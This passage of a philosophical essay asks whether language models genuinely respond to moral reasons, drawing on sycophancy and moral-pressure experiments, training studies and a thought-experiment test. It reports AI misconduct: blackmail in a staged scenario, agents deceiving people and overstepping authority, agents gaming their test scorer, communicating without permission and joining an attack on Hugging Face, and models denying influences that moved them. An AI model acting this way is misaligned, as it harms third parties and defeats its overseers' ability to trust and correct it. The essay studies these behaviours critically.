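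*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found almost the reverse of what Shapira and colleagues found about sources. The five models it tested, which handle images as well as text, gave in more often to a bare statement of a wrong answer (57.9%) than to an appeal to authority (45.1%) or to what other people think (39.8%). These rates are for the first challenge, and a bare statement was still the most effective when the pressure continued over several turns. The two experiments used different models and questions, so their results don't contradict each other, but they make it risky to say that language models in general follow better sources.

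For moral questions, the largest experiment is Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, which collected 972,000 responses from nine models. All nine are older than the ones Shapira and colleagues tested, and GPT-4o is the best known. The researchers asked a question with two possible answers, and then told the model that experts, or most people, favored the answer it had not chosen. They gave no argument for that answer. Their measure of selectivity is

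*A* = (share of wrong first answers that the model corrects) / (share of right first answers that it abandons)

A model that never discriminates between good and bad pressure has an *A* of about 1. GPT-4o corrected 20.9% of its wrong answers about facts and abandoned 6.4% of its right ones, so its *A* for facts was about 3.3. For moral questions it corrected 15.3% and abandoned 13.1%, and its *A* was about 1.2. The averages for all nine models were:

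| Type of question | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Average *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 40.2% | 31.8% | 1.58 |
| Moral | 36.8% | 37.1% | 1.04 |

(The last column averages the nine models' own ratios, so it differs from the ratio of the averages.) Asking the models to reason step by step made them change both right and wrong answers more often. Telling them to judge independently of other people's opinions made them change both less often, but neither instruction made them more selective about which answers they changed.

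Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't tell good moral pressure from bad, but this inference has a problem. Before anyone applied pressure, the models' moral answers matched the benchmark's only 50.3% of the time, which is about chance. Both kinds of pressure pushed against the model's own first answer. If those first answers were unrelated to the benchmark's, then labeling some right and others wrong divides them more or less at random, and we would expect a model to abandon both at the same rate. Strangely, GPT-4o also got 84.7% of the factual questions right but did no better than chance on the moral ones, so something may be wrong with the questions, the labels or the format.

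Their comparison of confident answers is more informative. When a model assigned its first answer a probability above 90%, misleading pressure still overturned 41.2% of moral answers but only 19.3% of factual ones. So even when these models appeared sure, they changed their moral answers more readily than their factual ones.

*SPINE* (2026) tests models under pressure that continues for many turns, as it often does in real conversations. It separates models that never knew the correct position from models that stated it and later gave it up. All the models gave in more often as the conversation went on. They resisted better when the user pressed an unethical request than when the user insisted on a false assumption. Among commercial models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 gave in least often.

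If a model explains why it shouldn't help with something, then helps after ten more messages that contain no new reason, it seems more like Matilda, who knew she should leave the dance, than like someone who can't see the objection. Its failure is closer to one of reactivity than of receptivity.

Claude Sonnet 5 did well on this test but adopted the user's answer 78% of the time in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues. It may hold its position in a long argument yet readily adopt an answer the user suggests to a multiple-choice question. Results can also depend on small details of a test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, shows that moving the instruction about answer format changed how often models gave in, and warns that such a detail can determine which model looks more sycophantic. The audit still found sycophancy, since the models it tested gave in to rebuttals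 of every strength.

The main finding in 2025 was that larger models were less sycophantic. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found that sycophancy was up to 81.4% lower in larger models within a family and up to 21.6% lower in models trained to reason. The 2026 experiments make these results harder to interpret, because models that give in less often may also ignore more good corrections.

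### The same question in different words

A judge who responds to reasons should give the same verdict regardless of the order of the options. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested this in *Consistency Is Not Validity* with a small model from Google's Gemma 4 family on 680 scenarios without a clear answer. Reversing the options changed its verdict in 14.3% of them. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the model ran at a temperature of 0.7.

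Irrelevant or barely relevant additions have larger effects. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked models from five families to make choices such as whether to save five young people or six old ones. They then added a cue for one side, such as saying that the user would prefer to save the young, and in other trials the matching cue for the other side. Across three sets of questions, the cues changed how often a model chose an option by an average of 12 to 18 percentage points. Running the same questions again without a cue changed the result by only 1 to 2.5 points.

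In an extreme case, Blandfort and colleagues changed how a DeepSeek model answered a question about old and young people by adding one sentence about which group "a helpful and thoughtful AI assistant" would favor. The model had chosen one answer 47% of the time, and the added sentence raised that to 95% or lowered it to 2%, depending on the group it named. On two of the sets, 10% to 18% of the clear effects of such cues were in the opposite direction, with models moving away from the side the cue supported. Letting models reason before answering made them less sensitive to a user's preferences and to emotional appeals, but considerably more sensitive to examples of earlier choices, even when those choices had saved the smaller group.

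A user's wish to save the young is a poor reason for a model to let more people die, but some other cues are better reasons than they first appear. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on stories in which a narrator describes a conflict and the model decides who is to blame. Adding persuasive details changed 10.0% to 12.1% of verdicts, depending on the model. Models tended to believe narrators who blamed themselves and to become suspicious of those who made excuses. A human listener might sensibly do the same, so a changed verdict isn't always a mistake.

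Models may also react to details that people would correctly ignore. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) finds that people's judgments hardly change when someone adds redundant information to an obvious case, such as a family tie that doesn't override a professional duty, while language models often treat the same detail as very important. This would be an odd sort of receptivity, in which the model recognizes many considerations but gives some of them too much weight.

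Morally irrelevant details can change a model's moral judgments. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) borrows the idea of such distractors from human psychology, where experiments have suggested that the smell of cinnamon rolls or the level of background noise can affect moral judgment. According to *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), these distractors can shift a model's judgments by more than 30%, even in scenarios with a clear answer. If people are affected too, whether this counts against models' responsiveness to reasons depends on the size of the effect, because nobody concludes that people are unresponsive to reasons.

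*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* also presents contrary evidence that models identify the morally relevant facts in a case, and weigh the resulting considerations, at least as well as human experts. It attributes some of the low scores in earlier tests to ambiguous wording and to scoring rubrics that left out legitimate considerations. Both findings could be true. A model might list all the right considerations about the dead fish and weigh them sensibly, but reach a different verdict the next day because the report began with an unrelated sad story.

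The best-known earlier experiment, reported in Cheung, Maier and Lieder's *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2025), gave 22 realistic dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. In moral dilemmas the models were more inclined than the people to endorse doing nothing. A second study with 490 participants confirmed this and also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", however the question was phrased. Such a model might say no when asked whether to report a colleague and no again when asked whether to keep quiet, although the two answers recommend opposite things.

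The people in the study showed no such tendency, and the researchers think fine-tuning may have introduced it in the models. According to 404 Media, they suspect that companies train chatbots to match what the companies and their users regard as good behavior, and that such lay intuitions "can be a bad guide to moral AI". A model that says no to everything is cautious, but it isn't responding to what is at stake. Later experiments have tested newer models on many more kinds of cue, but none of the results above suggests that sensitivity to wording has gone away.

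### Teaching the reasons

A correction made in a conversation lasts only as long as that conversation, unless someone stores it. Developers can make it permanent by training the model further, either by only showing it the behavior they want or by also teaching it why that behavior is better. If the plant system had learned only from examples to stop the line for dead fish, it might do nothing about dead birds.

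Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) compares training a model on examples of good responses with training it on the same responses with ethical deliberation included. One of its tests is a staged scenario that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail someone. According to Clauday's summary, *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, the model originally resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. The rate fell to 15% after training on the responses alone and to 3% after training on the responses with deliberation.

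The improvement may not extend to situations that look nothing like the training examples. Anthropic reports that training on prompts very similar to the blackmail test greatly reduced blackmail but didn't improve the model's results on a separate automated assessment of its conduct. The model resembled the Matilda who would stop dancing for exactly $1,000, since its conduct improved only in situations like those it had practiced.

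Anthropic had more success with training material that was unlike the test. In one set of conversations, a user, not the model, faces an ethical dilemma, and the model gives advice. About 3 million tokens (words or word fragments) of these conversations reduced misconduct as much as 84 million tokens of scenarios that imitated the test. Fictional stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants its models to have. Anthropic concludes that demonstrations of good behavior are often insufficient, and that its best methods taught the model to explain why some actions are better than others.

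Anthropic was testing its own model with its own methods, and much depends on how well its automated assessment measures conduct. But a related experiment isolates the effect of the reasons more clearly. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* outlines how researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program trained models on documents that described and explained a set of values before fine-tuning them on examples. In a toy version, two models read documents about different values and then received identical fine-tuning on cheese preferences. Anthropic found that each model extended those preferences in line with the value it had read about, even to art and transportation. Since the examples were the same, the difference must have come from the documents.

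This shows that reasons in the training text can affect what a model does in new cases, which a list of correct verdicts couldn't do. The method worked for either value, so it doesn't show whether a model would adopt a good reason over a bad one.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment is an earlier approach along similar lines. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains that the approach starts from the observation that models that reason well give safer answers when they have the relevant safety policy in front of them. Including every policy in every conversation would take up too much space, so developers train the model to identify the relevant policy and reason from it without reading it first. For this training, they collect harmless and harmful requests, label each with a safety category, and match each category with its policy.

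A model trained in this way learns which rule applies as well as which requests to refuse, but it may not learn why anyone adopted the rule. The swindlers at Acme could likewise learn which rules apply from the old safety manual without learning the reasons for them. Anthropic's method is meant to teach the reasons behind the rule, which might matter most in cases that no policy mentions.

Training a model to argue well is different again, and the results are less encouraging. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues took 156 dilemmas from classic novels, having used a logic solver to confirm that nobody could satisfy both of the duties in conflict. The small Gemma model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the standpoint of an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, and compared them in pairs. Training then made it more likely to write arguments of the kind it had preferred. Its preferences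 among arguments matched those of human raters reasonably well, so the reward was not an absurd one. Afterwards, the researchers tested it on other material:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options are reversed | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever is telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
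| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more consistent but no better at judging. It also used "must" and "should" more often and words such as "because" and "though" less often, so it sounded more confident while giving fewer explanations and concessions. This was one small model, rewarded according to its own judgment of its arguments, whereas Anthropic's models learned from explanations that accompanied conduct the developers had already judged good. The comparison suggests that learning to produce arguments that sound good is a poor substitute for learning from such explanations.

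### What models say and what they do

The moral verdicts in most of these experiments cost the model nothing. Geng and colleagues also looked at behavior, by asking a model what it would do or by giving it simulated tools to choose from. For example, a model that supports veganism ought to pick a vegan restaurant. After ten rounds of persuasion with facts, the rates of change were:

| Model | Changed its stated view | Changed its behavior |
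|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 37.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 19.4% |

GPT-5 seems to have accepted many arguments that it didn't act on, which looks like receptivity without reactivity. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the reverse pattern, changing its behavior more often than its stated views. But these are overall rates, so they don't show how often the same argument changed a model's view but not its behavior. Stated views changed early in the conversation, while behavior kept changing as it got longer, so GPT-5's gap might have been smaller in longer conversations.

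Models can also be wrong about what influenced them. When a cue backfired in their experiments, Blandfort and colleagues asked the model whether anything had tried to influence its choice. In 78% of these cases, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had made any difference. The reasons a model gives may therefore not be the ones that influenced its choice. This problem affects every experiment in which a model explains itself.

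How AI agents behave in longer tasks is a harder test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their authority to finish, or to seem to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were being tested took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done and how they had reasoned. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt 2026; opening reproduced by beSpacific 2026) says that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages without permission, and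 that agents worked for days on tricking the program that scored their test. About 700 of the 1,200 joined the attack, according to METR's August 2026 report.

At least one agent appears to have recognized a reason not to join other agents in conduct that harmed Hugging Face. A reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes its recorded reasoning. The agent worked out that another agent was probably behind some harmful material, called the conduct "malicious", and decided to take no part. It therefore appears to have been both receptive and reactive, since it noticed what was wrong and acted accordingly, even though it was working on the same kind of test as the agents that joined in. However, security engineers also use "malicious" as a neutral label for software, so the word alone doesn't prove that the agent saw the harm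 to Hugging Face as a reason.

If the other agents ran on the same model as the one that refused, then that model could recognize the reason in circumstances like theirs. But an agent that joined in may never have considered whether the attack was wrong, or it may have considered this and gone ahead. Only in the second case did it fail to act on a reason it recognized, and we can't infer from one agent's refusal which case was more common among the 700.

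The table groups the main findings by whether they bear on receptivity or reactivity, the two halves of reasons-responsiveness. A model's verdicts count as evidence about receptivity, while its conduct, or its abandoning a position it had already stated, counts as evidence about reactivity.

| Kind of test | Receptivity | Reactivity |
|---|---|---|
| Moral argument | Models move mainly toward nearby views (Wang and Koch). Persuasion rarely works in clear-cut cases (Huang and colleagues). | Persuasion changed GPT-5's behavior less often than its stated views, and Claude Sonnet 4's more often (Geng and colleagues). |
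| Bare disagreement | Models give more weight to credible sources, but those that resist users also resist good corrections (Shapira and colleagues). | Models state the correct position, then abandon it more often as pressure continues (*SPINE*). |
| Wording, order and cues | Short cues shift choices by 12 to 18 points (Blandfort and colleagues). Most models lean toward "no" however someone phrases the question (Cheung and colleagues). | These experiments tested only verdicts. |
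| Training | Rewarding good arguments made verdicts steadier but no better (De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues). | Training with deliberation cut blackmail from 22% to 3%, and training without it to 15% (Clauday). |
| Agents at work | One agent's reasoning called the conduct malicious (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*). | That agent stayed out, while about 700 others joined in. |

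## Can genuine responsiveness be told apart from an imitation?

The OpenAI agent that called the attack on Hugging Face "malicious" and stayed out of it did what a person with a conscience might have done. But a system that had learned from text how such people talk and act might have done the same, even if the harm itself made no difference to it. Whether that would be mere imitation depends on what "genuine" means, and the word has at least three senses.

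### Pattern, process and motive

A hospital receptionist gives a patient's address to a florist who calls, but refuses it to a caller who seems to be the violent ex-husband the patient is hiding from. If we call her responsiveness genuine, we might mean that her answers follow the right pattern, changing when the morally relevant facts change and otherwise staying the same. We might mean that the process inside her that produces them is itself sensitive to reasons. Or we might mean that she has the right motive, and refuses because the patient would be in danger rather than for some other reason that happens to favor refusing.

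She could have the right pattern without the right process. Suppose a conscientious colleague tells her through an earpiece what to say to each caller. Her answers are as good as before, but if the earpiece broke, she would read out any address to anyone. She could also have the right process and the wrong motive. Suppose she works out for herself which callers are dangerous and sees that the danger counts against helping them, but would help them anyway if the hospital didn't dismiss staff for it.

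Older criteria for artificial moral agents often assumed that people could inspect how a system worked. Language models are opaque and partly random, so *Black Box Deployed* (Brophy, 2025) proposes judging them by ten functional criteria instead, including agreement with moral standards and sensitivity to context.

Fischer and Ravizza require that the right process produce an agent's conduct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they treat her responses in other possible situations only as evidence about what caused her actual conduct. When the receptionist wears the earpiece, it is her colleague who recognizes the reasons. The theory does not restrict what the process is made of.

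The theory doesn't require the right motive, and could hardly require it, since it has to cover people who are to blame for ignoring a moral reason. The receptionist who fears dismissal has guidance control when she refuses, and she would be to blame if she gave the address away. Her motive matters to whether she deserves any credit for refusing.

### Doing right by accident

Immanuel Kant described a grocer who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. On the account the philosopher Nomy Arpaly gives in *Moral Worth*, he earns no credit because a person deserves praise for a right action only if she did it for the reasons that make it right. The grocer would cheat if cheating paid, but he would earn no credit even if self-interest were a reliable guide. If an invisible hand always made the fair price the profitable one, he would do right every time, but still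 by accident, just as someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal reads a great novel by accident.

Developers who reward a model for answers that people approve of are trying to create something like the invisible hand. If the scorers approved only of right answers, a model that responded only to signs of likely approval would always do right. It would deserve no more credit than the grocer, and no record of good conduct could distinguish it from a model that responded to the reasons themselves. We could tell them apart only in cases where the right answer differs from the one people approve of.

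Philosophers disagree about which motives give an action moral worth. *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds* (Tal and Tierney 2023) describes two views. On the first, an action has moral worth if the agent does it because it is right. On the second, which Arpaly holds, the agent must act because of the features that make it right. Arpaly argues against the first view with the example of Ron, an extremist who thinks that killing is wrong only if the victim is Jewish. Ron wants to kill Tamara but refrains because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. He does the right thing because he thinks it is right, but her being Jewish isn't what makes killing her wrong.

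Her other main example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes this is stealing from Jim's owner, and he resolves to turn Jim in. When the chance comes, he can't do it, and he scolds himself for being weak. On Arpaly's reading, Huck can't betray Jim largely because he has come to see Jim as a person like himself during their time together. He acts for a moral reason without knowing it is one. If he had merely been squeamish, the way people are drawn to animals with big eyes, he would deserve no credit.

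If Arpaly is right, a model could act for a moral reason without having a correct moral theory or being able to explain why it acted. The patient's danger would still have to be what actually led it to refuse.

In a 2015 discussion of weapons that choose their own targets, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that machines can't meet this kind of requirement. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (Simpson, 2024) summarizes their argument as the claim that deploying such weapons would be wrong even if they made moral decisions as well as people do, because they could not act for the right reasons in matters of life and death. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser compare the weapons to a sociopathic soldier, whom we would be uneasy about sending to war. They accept that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh the objection.

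Simpson thinks the argument is unsound. Its weakest premise seems to be that no machine could act for a reason. If acting for a reason takes something like belief, the premise depends on whether what a state does can make it a belief, the question Silver and Velasquez disagreed about in the case of companies. The premise also concerns motive rather than control, so even if it is true, a machine that could not earn praise in Arpaly's sense might still satisfy Fischer and Ravizza's control condition, and so be open to blame.

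People who build such machines also have practical reasons to give them the right pattern of responses. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots would have to tell combatants from noncombatants and, because they will sometimes make mistakes, should also be able to interpret and respond to human blame. An engineer could want these abilities without caring whether the robot had any motives. We should therefore expect machines that respond well to blame, whether or not their responsiveness is genuine.

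### Answers the model has already read

Google DeepMind researchers and academics from several universities address imitation in a 2026 *Nature* paper (Haas et al.). According to UAB Reporter (2026), which is published by the university of co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, the paper distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

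Most existing tests measure performance. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, says that evaluations have focused mainly on whether models can match human judgments. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* adds that benchmarks reach different conclusions about what models can do because they define moral competence differently.

A model's agreement with human moral judgments is weak evidence of genuine responsiveness, because its training text includes the standard moral puzzles and commentary on them. A good answer may only show that the model has read the question before. Haas and colleagues recommend new questions that models could not have seen, designed to prevent them from succeeding by guessing the expected answer. One of theirs involves artificial insemination and tangled family relations. A model that relied on resemblance might condemn the arrangement because it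 sounds like incest, without checking whether whatever makes incest wrong is present.

They also recommend asking the same question in several formats and changing both details that should matter and details that shouldn't. For example, lying to one's wife is usually wrong but may be fine if the lie is part of planning a surprise party. The day of the week on which one lies makes no difference. May says that a system that doesn't respond to the relevant reasons isn't competent, however good its predictions. He doesn't think current systems are competent, but he thinks future ones might be.

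Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* is much more optimistic and concludes that the best models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. It invites readers to check by giving one of these models their own dilemmas. This is a reasonable way to assess performance, and the model is less likely to have read those dilemmas before. But a single good answer to each dilemma can't show which facts the answer depended on, so we also have to change the facts and see whether the answer changes.

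### A test with invented numbers

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to decide whether to give out patients' addresses. A caller says he is an old friend of a patient and asks where she lives. Researchers run this request many times and record how often the model refuses. They then add a message from a staff member. In one version, the staff member says that the patient is hiding from a violent ex-husband, who has been calling people and posing as an old friend. In the other, she insists just as urgently that the model must not give out the address, but admits that she has no particular reason.

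| Refusals | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 10% | 10% |
| Message giving a moral reason | 80% | 80% |
| Insistence without a reason | 70% | 14% |

If the researchers had compared only the first two rows, the models would have looked equally responsive, since the reason raises refusals by 70 points in both. The effect of the reason over and above pressure is

*D* = P(refuse | reason) − P(refuse | insistence)

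For Model A, *D* is 80 − 70 = 10 points, so most of its apparent response to the patient's danger is a response to someone being insistent. For Model B, *D* is 80 − 14 = 66 points.

Even the 10 points could be due to chance. With 100 runs of each version, the standard error of Model A's *D* is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.06

or about 6 points, so a gap of 10 is less than two standard errors from zero. With 1,000 runs of each, the standard error falls to about 2 points, and the gap would be hard to dismiss. Model B's 66 points are clear either way.

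A small *D* doesn't prove that Model A fails to respond to the reason, because insistence had already raised its refusals to 70%, which left little room for the reason to add more. To test this, researchers could put the fact about the ex-husband in the patient's file, where nobody is urging anything. If Model A then refuses 75% of the time, it responds to the danger and also yields to insistence. If it refuses 12% of the time, insistence caused nearly all of the earlier refusals.

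Next, the researchers vary the strength of the reason. Model C has exactly the same scores as Model B in the table above, but the two come apart when the staff member gives weaker reasons:

| Reason given for refusing | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| The patient dislikes surprise visits | 20% | 60% |
| The caller has been pestering her for money | 45% | 15% |
| The caller may be her violent ex-husband | 80% | 80% |

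Model B refuses more often as the reason gets stronger. Model C is like the Matilda who would stop dancing for $1,000 but not for $1,001. Researchers should look for an explanation before dismissing Model C's pattern, as Fischer and Ravizza's imagined interviewer would. Model C may treat a request for money as a sign that the caller is a relative. If small changes in wording reveal no such explanation, its high score for the ex-husband is poor evidence that it recognizes danger as a reason.

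Some changes to a case, such as a different ethnic group for the patient, should not affect the answer. If Model B protects patients of one ethnic group more than another in otherwise identical cases, it resembles Ron. The answer should reverse, however, if the caller turns out to be an ambulance crew on the way to the patient, because refusing then puts her in danger. A model that still refuses because the file mentions an ex-husband has learned to react to a word rather than to the reason for refusing.

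Finally, the researchers connect the model to software that can send the address, and compare its answers with its actions. Suppose Models B and D each answer in 80 of 100 runs that the address should stay private. In those runs, Model B withholds it 76 times (95%) and Model D 32 times (40%). Model D is receptive to the reason but much less reactive to it. It may still meet the moderate standard, which requires little reactivity, but a hospital should not rely on it.

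### What the test could miss

The test measures how a model responds to certain reasons presented in certain ways, so it could miss a blind spot like that of Tony, who recognized everyone's pain except one victim's. It could also underestimate a model. RIET Lab tested whether twelve leading models could apply a moral principle to a case and set out the steps, and its follow-up experiments suggest that the output format and task framing, rather than an inability to reason, caused many of the low scores. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Once developers train models on tests like this one, good scores will again be weak evidence.

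Models can leave out or deny what moved them, as they usually did when Blandfort and colleagues' cues backfired, so asking a model why it refused, or reading the reasoning it writes before answering, may not reveal the actual reason. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) reviews other work on what models can report about themselves. Models fine-tuned to behave in a particular way could describe that tendency when asked. Lindsey added representations of known concepts to a model's internal states to test whether its reports about those states would change accordingly. Current models had some ability of this kind, but it was highly unreliable.

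Models can also describe a change of mind without clearly making one. Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, asked Claude Sonnet in November 2025 whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The model opposed a ban, partly because such companions can give "genuine comfort". Muhammad then asked it to reconsider in more critical terms, such as "manipulative targeting". It called for stronger regulation but still opposed a ban, arguing that we regulate social media and dating apps rather than ban them. Finally, Muhammad told it to suppose that long-term studies had found AI companions made users more withdrawn and worsened their mental health. It agreed that this contradicted its earlier claim and would make prohibition "more defensible", but never withdrew the claim.

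Muhammad's standard comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that giving a reason commits the speaker to claims she must be ready to defend or take back. By this standard, Muhammad concludes, the model was better at talking about good reasons than at being bound by them. This may be too harsh, because the studies were hypothetical, and a careful person might also answer "if that were so". The model also moved in the direction the evidence supported on the policy. Muhammad's criticism is more convincing on the critical vocabulary, which the model accepted as serious without explaining why exploiting lonely people calls for regulation rather than a ban.

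A model's explanation is still useful as a prediction that researchers can check. If Model B writes that it refused because of the ex-husband, they can remove him from the story and see whether it still refuses. If it stops refusing, the explanation gains support. Huck's explanation would fail this check. He blames weakness, but he would probably have turned Jim in if Jim had been a stranger.

### Looking inside the model

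The test shows which facts change a model's answers, but Fischer and Ravizza's theory is about the process that produces those answers. A language model's internal states are numbers that researchers can read and change, so its process is easier to inspect than a receptionist's.

In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) nevertheless thinks we won't be able to read beliefs and desires from these numbers for the foreseeable future. Researchers have trained probes, programs meant to detect from a model's internal states whether it takes a statement to be true. Levinstein and Herrmann found that such probes fail on changes as basic as negation, so a probe that works on "Paris is in France" might fail on "Paris is not in France". Later work found that probes for truthfulness can work on one task but fail on others. Another method treats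 the probability that a model will assent to a sentence as its degree of belief. That works only if the model aims only to report the truth, since a model trying to spare someone's feelings might assent to things it didn't believe.

These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will soon find a model's moral beliefs by scanning it. But we don't need to find those beliefs to learn whether the patient's danger helps to produce a refusal. Researchers could look for an internal state that appears when the staff member mentions the ex-husband, then suppress it without changing the message. If Model B's refusals fell from 80% to about 10% while its other answers stayed the same, that state would help produce the refusals. Shapira and colleagues did something similar when they switched off parameters that supported sycophancy.

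Showing that the state represents danger rather than, say, the topic of violence would take more work. Researchers would have to test cases that mention violence but involve no danger, such as a patient who writes crime novels, and cases of danger that don't mention violence. Internal analysis therefore depends on varying the cases, as the behavioral test does. It could show that a pattern came from the right kind of process, but researchers would need to know the pattern first.

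Fleig-Goldstein instead proposes a richer behavioral test, based on commitment to a norm rather than conformity to it. Conformity can't be the criterion for responsibility, because the people we hold to account for breaking a norm are those who didn't conform. On the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami's account, commitment includes being ready to criticize oneself, or accept criticism, after falling short, and to try to do better. Fleig-Goldstein argues that a system is committed to an aim if and only if it has a capacity for "meta-reflection", meaning that when its internal limits change, it changes its strategy so that it keeps pursuing the aim as well as its resources allow.

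Suppose the hospital's model normally reads a patient's whole file before answering, and its operators then cut its memory so that it can read only one page. A model committed to protecting patients would look for the page most likely to contain a warning, or delay its answer. A model that had only learned a routine might read the first page and release the address.

This is a good way to tell a flexible aim from a fixed habit, but a model could be just as flexible in trying to look protective. It too would search for the most important page, as long as somebody was checking its decisions. Trying to protect and trying to look protective lead to different behavior only when the model has reason to think nobody will check, just as we could learn whether Acme cared about the river only from a leak it expected nobody to discover.

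Fenoglio rejects the whole search because he thinks that making a commitment means occupying a position in a social practice, where others can challenge what a speaker says, impose sanctions, and stop treating the speaker as entitled to say it. On his view, no behavior could show that a model occupies such a position, however capable the model is, although he leaves open whether future institutions could give one to an AI system. If he is right, a perfect score would not make Model B answerable for anything.

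But an agent can have such a position without responding to reasons. The villagers can challenge Acme and sue it even if it considers only money. Someone stranded alone on an island has nobody to challenge her, but she can still see that it would be wrong to torment an animal. Fenoglio's condition may belong in a full account of responsibility, especially one that stresses our practice of demanding explanations from one another, but we would still need to ask what an agent can recognize and act on.

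### People and companies under the same test

Muhammad considers a version of the natural objection that this standard is too high. People forget what they said, overlook contradictions and cover a change of mind with vague talk of "nuance", so if we required clean revision in response to every piece of evidence, hardly any ordinary conversation would qualify. He grants that his test was narrow and his standard strict.

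The answer depends on what the standard demands. If genuine responsiveness required never giving in to mere insistence, many people would fail. A human receptionist might well score like Model A, since it is hard to refuse a colleague's urgent request. But we would not conclude that she couldn't recognize danger, and we would blame her if she gave the address to the ex-husband after hearing who he was. If the standard required the right motive every time, nearly everyone would fail, because people often keep promises and pay fares partly for fear of being caught. Arpaly describes Mary, who knows that a friend needs a book back but doesn't return it because it is freezing outside. Mary cares about morality, but not very much, so she is open to ordinary blame and still belongs to the moral community.

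The moderate standard requires less, and most adults would meet it. A model that met it to the same degree should not be disqualified for faults that humans share.

Companies are harder to test, because we can't put the same firm in the same situation a hundred times. But an inspector could send similar requests to all two hundred clinics in a chain and vary the facts from clinic to clinic. The company would count as responding to patients' danger if its clinics refused more often when the danger was greater, even where no fine or bad publicity was likely. If its refusals rose and fell only with the fines, it would be like Kant's grocer, who deals honestly only because it is good for business. Some real companies would probably fail the test. That is no objection to the standard, because we would learn nothing about companies from a test that all of them had to pass.

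The same standard can require different amounts of evidence. Suppose two students give the same correct answer in an exam, but one has seen the answer sheet. Both must meet the same standard for knowing the subject, but the answer is much weaker evidence that the student who saw the sheet meets it. When a receptionist protects a patient, the simplest explanation is that she saw the danger, because she has usually not read thousands of descriptions of receptionists protecting patients. A language model has read a great many, and a company may have paid a lawyer to write its reply. We can fairly ask both to respond to new cases, just as we would ask the student a question that wasn't on the sheet.

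## After training, does the system own its responses, or do its makers?

Suppose the hospital's language model passes every test and refuses to give out an address only when there is a good reason to. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, it would still lack guidance control unless the mechanism behind its refusals were its own. Its developers chose its training and could have trained it to give any address to anyone, so perhaps the refusals are the developers' own.

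### Taking responsibility for a mechanism

On Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition, a person makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for acting from it. This has three parts:

- She sees herself as a source of effects, recognizing that what she does changes what happens in the world.
- She accepts that others can fairly direct reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, at her.
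- She comes to see herself in these ways by appropriate means, and not because someone has tricked or brainwashed her.

Most children do this as they grow up. A girl knocks over her brother's tower and finds that he is angry with her. In time she comes to think his anger is fair. She doesn't need to repeat the process for each new action, because she has taken responsibility for acting from ordinary deliberation.

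The hospital's model could show signs of the first part. If it released an address by mistake, then warned the ward and became more careful with similar callers, it would be treating the release as something it had done. It could also apologize to the patient and tell her that her anger was fair. But developers can train a model to apologize, and could as easily have trained it to say that it is only a tool and that anger at it makes no sense. If the model would have described itself in whichever way its training rewarded, the third part is doubtful, because its view of itself doesn't depend on whether that view is true.

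Parents also teach children to accept blame, sometimes before the children deserve any. But the girl has seen the tower fall, so she has evidence for what her parents tell her. A model that learned about itself from records of the consequences of its actions would be in a better position than one that had only learned to apologize.

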